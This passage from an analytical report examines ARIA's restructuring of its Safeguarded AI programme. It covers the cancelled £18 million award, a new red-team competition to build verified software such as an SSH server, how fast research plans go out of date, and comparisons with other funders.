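The change soon reached the applications area, where ARIA also cancelled a planned second round for uses in the physical world, such as power grids and drug supply chains. According to ARIA's main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, in June 2026, existing projects would run to their scheduled end, and a few might get extensions. Contracts for work on the tools didn't change.

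Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. She published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to an expanded effort on tools. Countries had also become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, so the programme would concentrate on making society harder to attack.

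She is mainly concerned that AI writes software much faster than people can check it. She cites a test in which one of Anthropic's models rebuilt a 16,000-line program for analysing biological data, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The new tools should let many AI agents work on proofs at the same time and keep a record of failed attempts. Other software should help people review the specifications.

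A new £20 million competition opened the same month. In this call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the agency offered three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build and verify software that protects important systems. A separate team gets £2–3 million to attack what they build. Work proceeds in eight-week cycles:

| Weeks | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | Each team builds a component and proves that it meets a specification |
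| 7 | The attackers try to break it |
| 8 | The team studies the results and agrees a new target with ARIA |

One suggested target is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to servers remotely. A team could start by verifying the part that reads incoming messages and checks who is logging in, then add the part that handles several connections at once, and eventually produce a complete server. If AI improves faster than expected, the team can move to a harder target after eight weeks instead of finishing an outdated plan.

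A team that starts in September 2026 and stops in November 2027 has time for about seven cycles. ARIA expects each team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Computing for seven cycles would cost up to £1.4 million, roughly half of a typical award, so running AI agents may cost these teams about as much as employing people.

ARIA also made applying much easier. It limited proposals to five pages. It planned to make decisions 30 days after the July deadline and have work start a month later, a far shorter wait than the Horizon Europe average.

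The call is still open. ARIA originally planned to review later applications about once a month but now reviews them in quarterly batches, and it may fund nobody in a given batch. For the autumn batch, the cut-off was 31 October and applicants were to hear by 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. In December the programme's funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gave no dates for the next batch and said ARIA would announce the first winners in the coming months.

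The fixed end date makes a rolling call less useful because teams funded later have less time. A team that signs in late December 2026 has about eleven months. If the next batch follows three months later, its teams will have about eight, although ARIA said the projects would last 10 to 15 months. Italy's partnerships had the same problem on a larger scale when the EU facility closed.

### How quickly a plan can go out of date

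The general argument for changing course is that the longer a plan runs, the more likely AI progress is to make a planned task unnecessary. The next table shows the share of plans that would survive under two constant yearly risks, both invented.

| Length of plan | 10% risk each year | 30% risk each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 70% |
| 2 years | 81% | 49% |
| 3 years | 73% | 34% |
| 5 years | 59% | 17% |
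| 10 years | 35% | 3% |

With a 30% yearly risk, a funder can expect 2.1 useful results from three one-year plans if it chooses each one afresh. A single three-year plan has a 34% chance of producing anything useful, so its result would have to be worth about six times as much as a one-year plan's to justify the same money. That is plausible for a well-chosen long-term problem. For example, a method for telling whether an AI system is deceiving its users could easily be worth more than six benchmarks.

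Checking each year whether a task still needs doing also helps. If the funder stops paying at the end of any year in which AI has overtaken the plan, a three-year project receives money for 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.19 years on average. This saves 27% of the budget without stopping any project that would have succeeded. Real checks would save less, because directors sometimes stop the wrong project.

In this kind of review, the funder considers whether the result is still needed, rather than whether early experiments succeeded. Researchers aren't at fault if the need disappears, but they still lose the money if their grant is cancelled. In the earlier illustration of Manso's model, a new method is worth trying on a three-year grant if its chance of success is at least 25%, and a 30% yearly risk of cancellation raises that threshold to 31%. A funder can avoid this effect by giving the team a new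 task and continuing to pay it, as ARIA plans to do with its cybersecurity teams.

The risk also varies greatly between tasks. General models improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing code that passes tests or proofs that satisfy a checker. An 18-month project to train a specialised proof-writing model would therefore run a high risk of being overtaken by them. The risk is much lower for work on how much danger a controller may impose on the public, because higher model scores can't settle that question.

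If a company is first to release a model with the ability a safety team was trying to build, the world gets that ability sooner, and the funder loses only the money it could have spent on something else. The outcome is worse if the company's version is secret, unreliable or poorly suited to safety work.

### Whether tools last longer

ARIA responds to this problem by funding things that become more useful as AI improves. The best example is a proof checker, which was of little use to most programmers when proofs took years of expert work. It becomes very valuable if an AI agent can write a proof overnight, because the checker can verify the proof without anyone having to trust the agent.

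Dalrymple expects the benefit to go both ways. AI companies need hard problems to train their models on, and a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. If companies train their models with ARIA's free tools, later models should be better at using them, which would make the tools even more valuable.

This is plausible, and recent results in formal verification support part of it. But companies can already train on existing proof checkers, such as Lean, so ARIA's tools have to offer something those don't. Ammann's answer is a common language broad enough to cover software, physical systems, uncertainty and neural networks. She compares the aim to the relational model, the 1970 theory behind most modern databases. Such a language might last for decades, but it might also prove unnecessary if AI agents can translate between older languages well enough.

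Software for using the tools could go out of date much sooner. The verifier Vibecheck took two months to build, so a 30-month contract for a user interface may also be longer than the job now requires. ARIA had some protection because the original software contracts included a decision after 12 months on whether to continue.

The cancelled award also leaves open who will maintain the software, which has to be kept working if it is to gain value as AI improves. Under the old schedule, the organisation that won the £18 million would have taken over maintenance in August or September 2027. That organisation will now never exist, and in May 2026 Ammann listed maintenance among the programme's unanswered questions.

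### What the change cost

The most obvious harm was to applicants. If all five preparatory grants went ahead, the teams put between 1.5 and 3 person-years into their bids. ARIA paid for that work but gave nothing to anyone who applied without a grant. Some applicants had probably also asked funders for pledges and scientists to promise to leave their jobs, which would be hard to ask of them again.

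Continuing would have been worse, though, if Dalrymple was right that nobody was likely to win, because the teams would have finished their bids and prepared for interviews for nothing. ARIA could have reduced the loss by asking in April for a few pages on what general models wouldn't be able to do by 2027. The new competition's five-page limit suggests that ARIA learned from this.

The change also depended heavily on one person's forecast. Dalrymple had designed the original programme around his view of AI progress, then cancelled its largest part because that view had changed. He says four people took part in the decision and mentions no outside review. A committee might have taken months to reach the same conclusion, and ARIA could have signed a contract by then.

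So far the forecast looks partly right. In 2026 general models wrote long proofs about real software, which was close to one of the award's four jobs. This is weaker evidence about whether they can build a trustworthy model of a power grid or train a controller that provably keeps it stable. ARIA might have kept some protection in case the forecast was wrong if it had planned six awards of £3 million and cancelled only those that seemed most likely to be overtaken. It had chosen a single winner for reasons of security and governance, so it had to either keep or cancel the whole award.

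The third drawback is the move towards work with quick results. Dalrymple gave speed as a reason for the change, arguing that if AI will transform society soon, the programme has to have an effect sooner, and that new software gives faster feedback than new equipment in a power station. Attackers can test a piece of software in a week, but it takes longer to learn whether a world model of a drug supply chain leaves out something important.

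HASH, a British start-up, is an example of how this affected the physical applications. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. It was a natural candidate for the second round, which ARIA then cancelled. The team is working with industrial partners on possible products, so its effort isn't necessarily wasted, but its knowledge of drug supply chains doesn't easily transfer to building a verified SSH server.

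The new work also answers a narrower safety question. A verified server is useful because it can keep out attackers, including AI systems, but it can't check whether an AI agent's plan will hurt people, which the gatekeeper was meant to do. That question is now left mostly to the theorists. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, at least 11 of the 22 theory projects were still active by September 2026 and at least seven had closed, though some of the closed projects may have finished on time.

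Other public money may fund some of the theory. ARIA's *Funding* page lists a £49.8 million sister programme, Scaling Trust, on how AI agents can deal safely with agents they don't trust. It offers research groups £100,000 to £3 million for fundamental work, including finding guarantees for security that seems to hold in practice. A theorist of AI deception might get funding there, although her work would have to fit the new theme.

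### What other agencies' experience can tell us

ARIA follows DARPA in giving individual directors unusual freedom to choose and change projects. DARPA's HACMS programme, which also paid attackers to test its systems, is a good precedent for ARIA's new competition. Its success is little help in judging the cancellation, though, because it doesn't show how often DARPA's directors stop projects or how often they are right to do so.

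How much is lost when a funder stops a project depends heavily on the timing. ARIA ended its competition before anyone had signed a contract or moved to Britain for the job. When CSIRO withdrew from seL4, it broke up a working group with years of shared knowledge. An agency that wants to limit such losses should therefore question its plans mostly before the award, which is easier if it makes awards quickly. The 12-month decision in ARIA's software contracts falls between these two cases, because each team has hired people by then but still has more than half of its contract left.

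To find out whether directors stop the right projects, someone would have to track what happened to the stopped ones, particularly those that found money elsewhere. The directors were too impatient if most of the stopped projects later succeeded, and may have waited too long to stop them if none did.

ARIA is unusually well placed to check its decision. The preparatory teams were supposed to choose measures for each of the four jobs and predict the scores they would reach by the end of 2027. If drafts of those measures and predictions still exist, ARIA could test ordinary AI models on the same measures when the programme ends. If the models scored well below the teams' predictions, the £18 million would probably have bought something that AI companies didn't supply.
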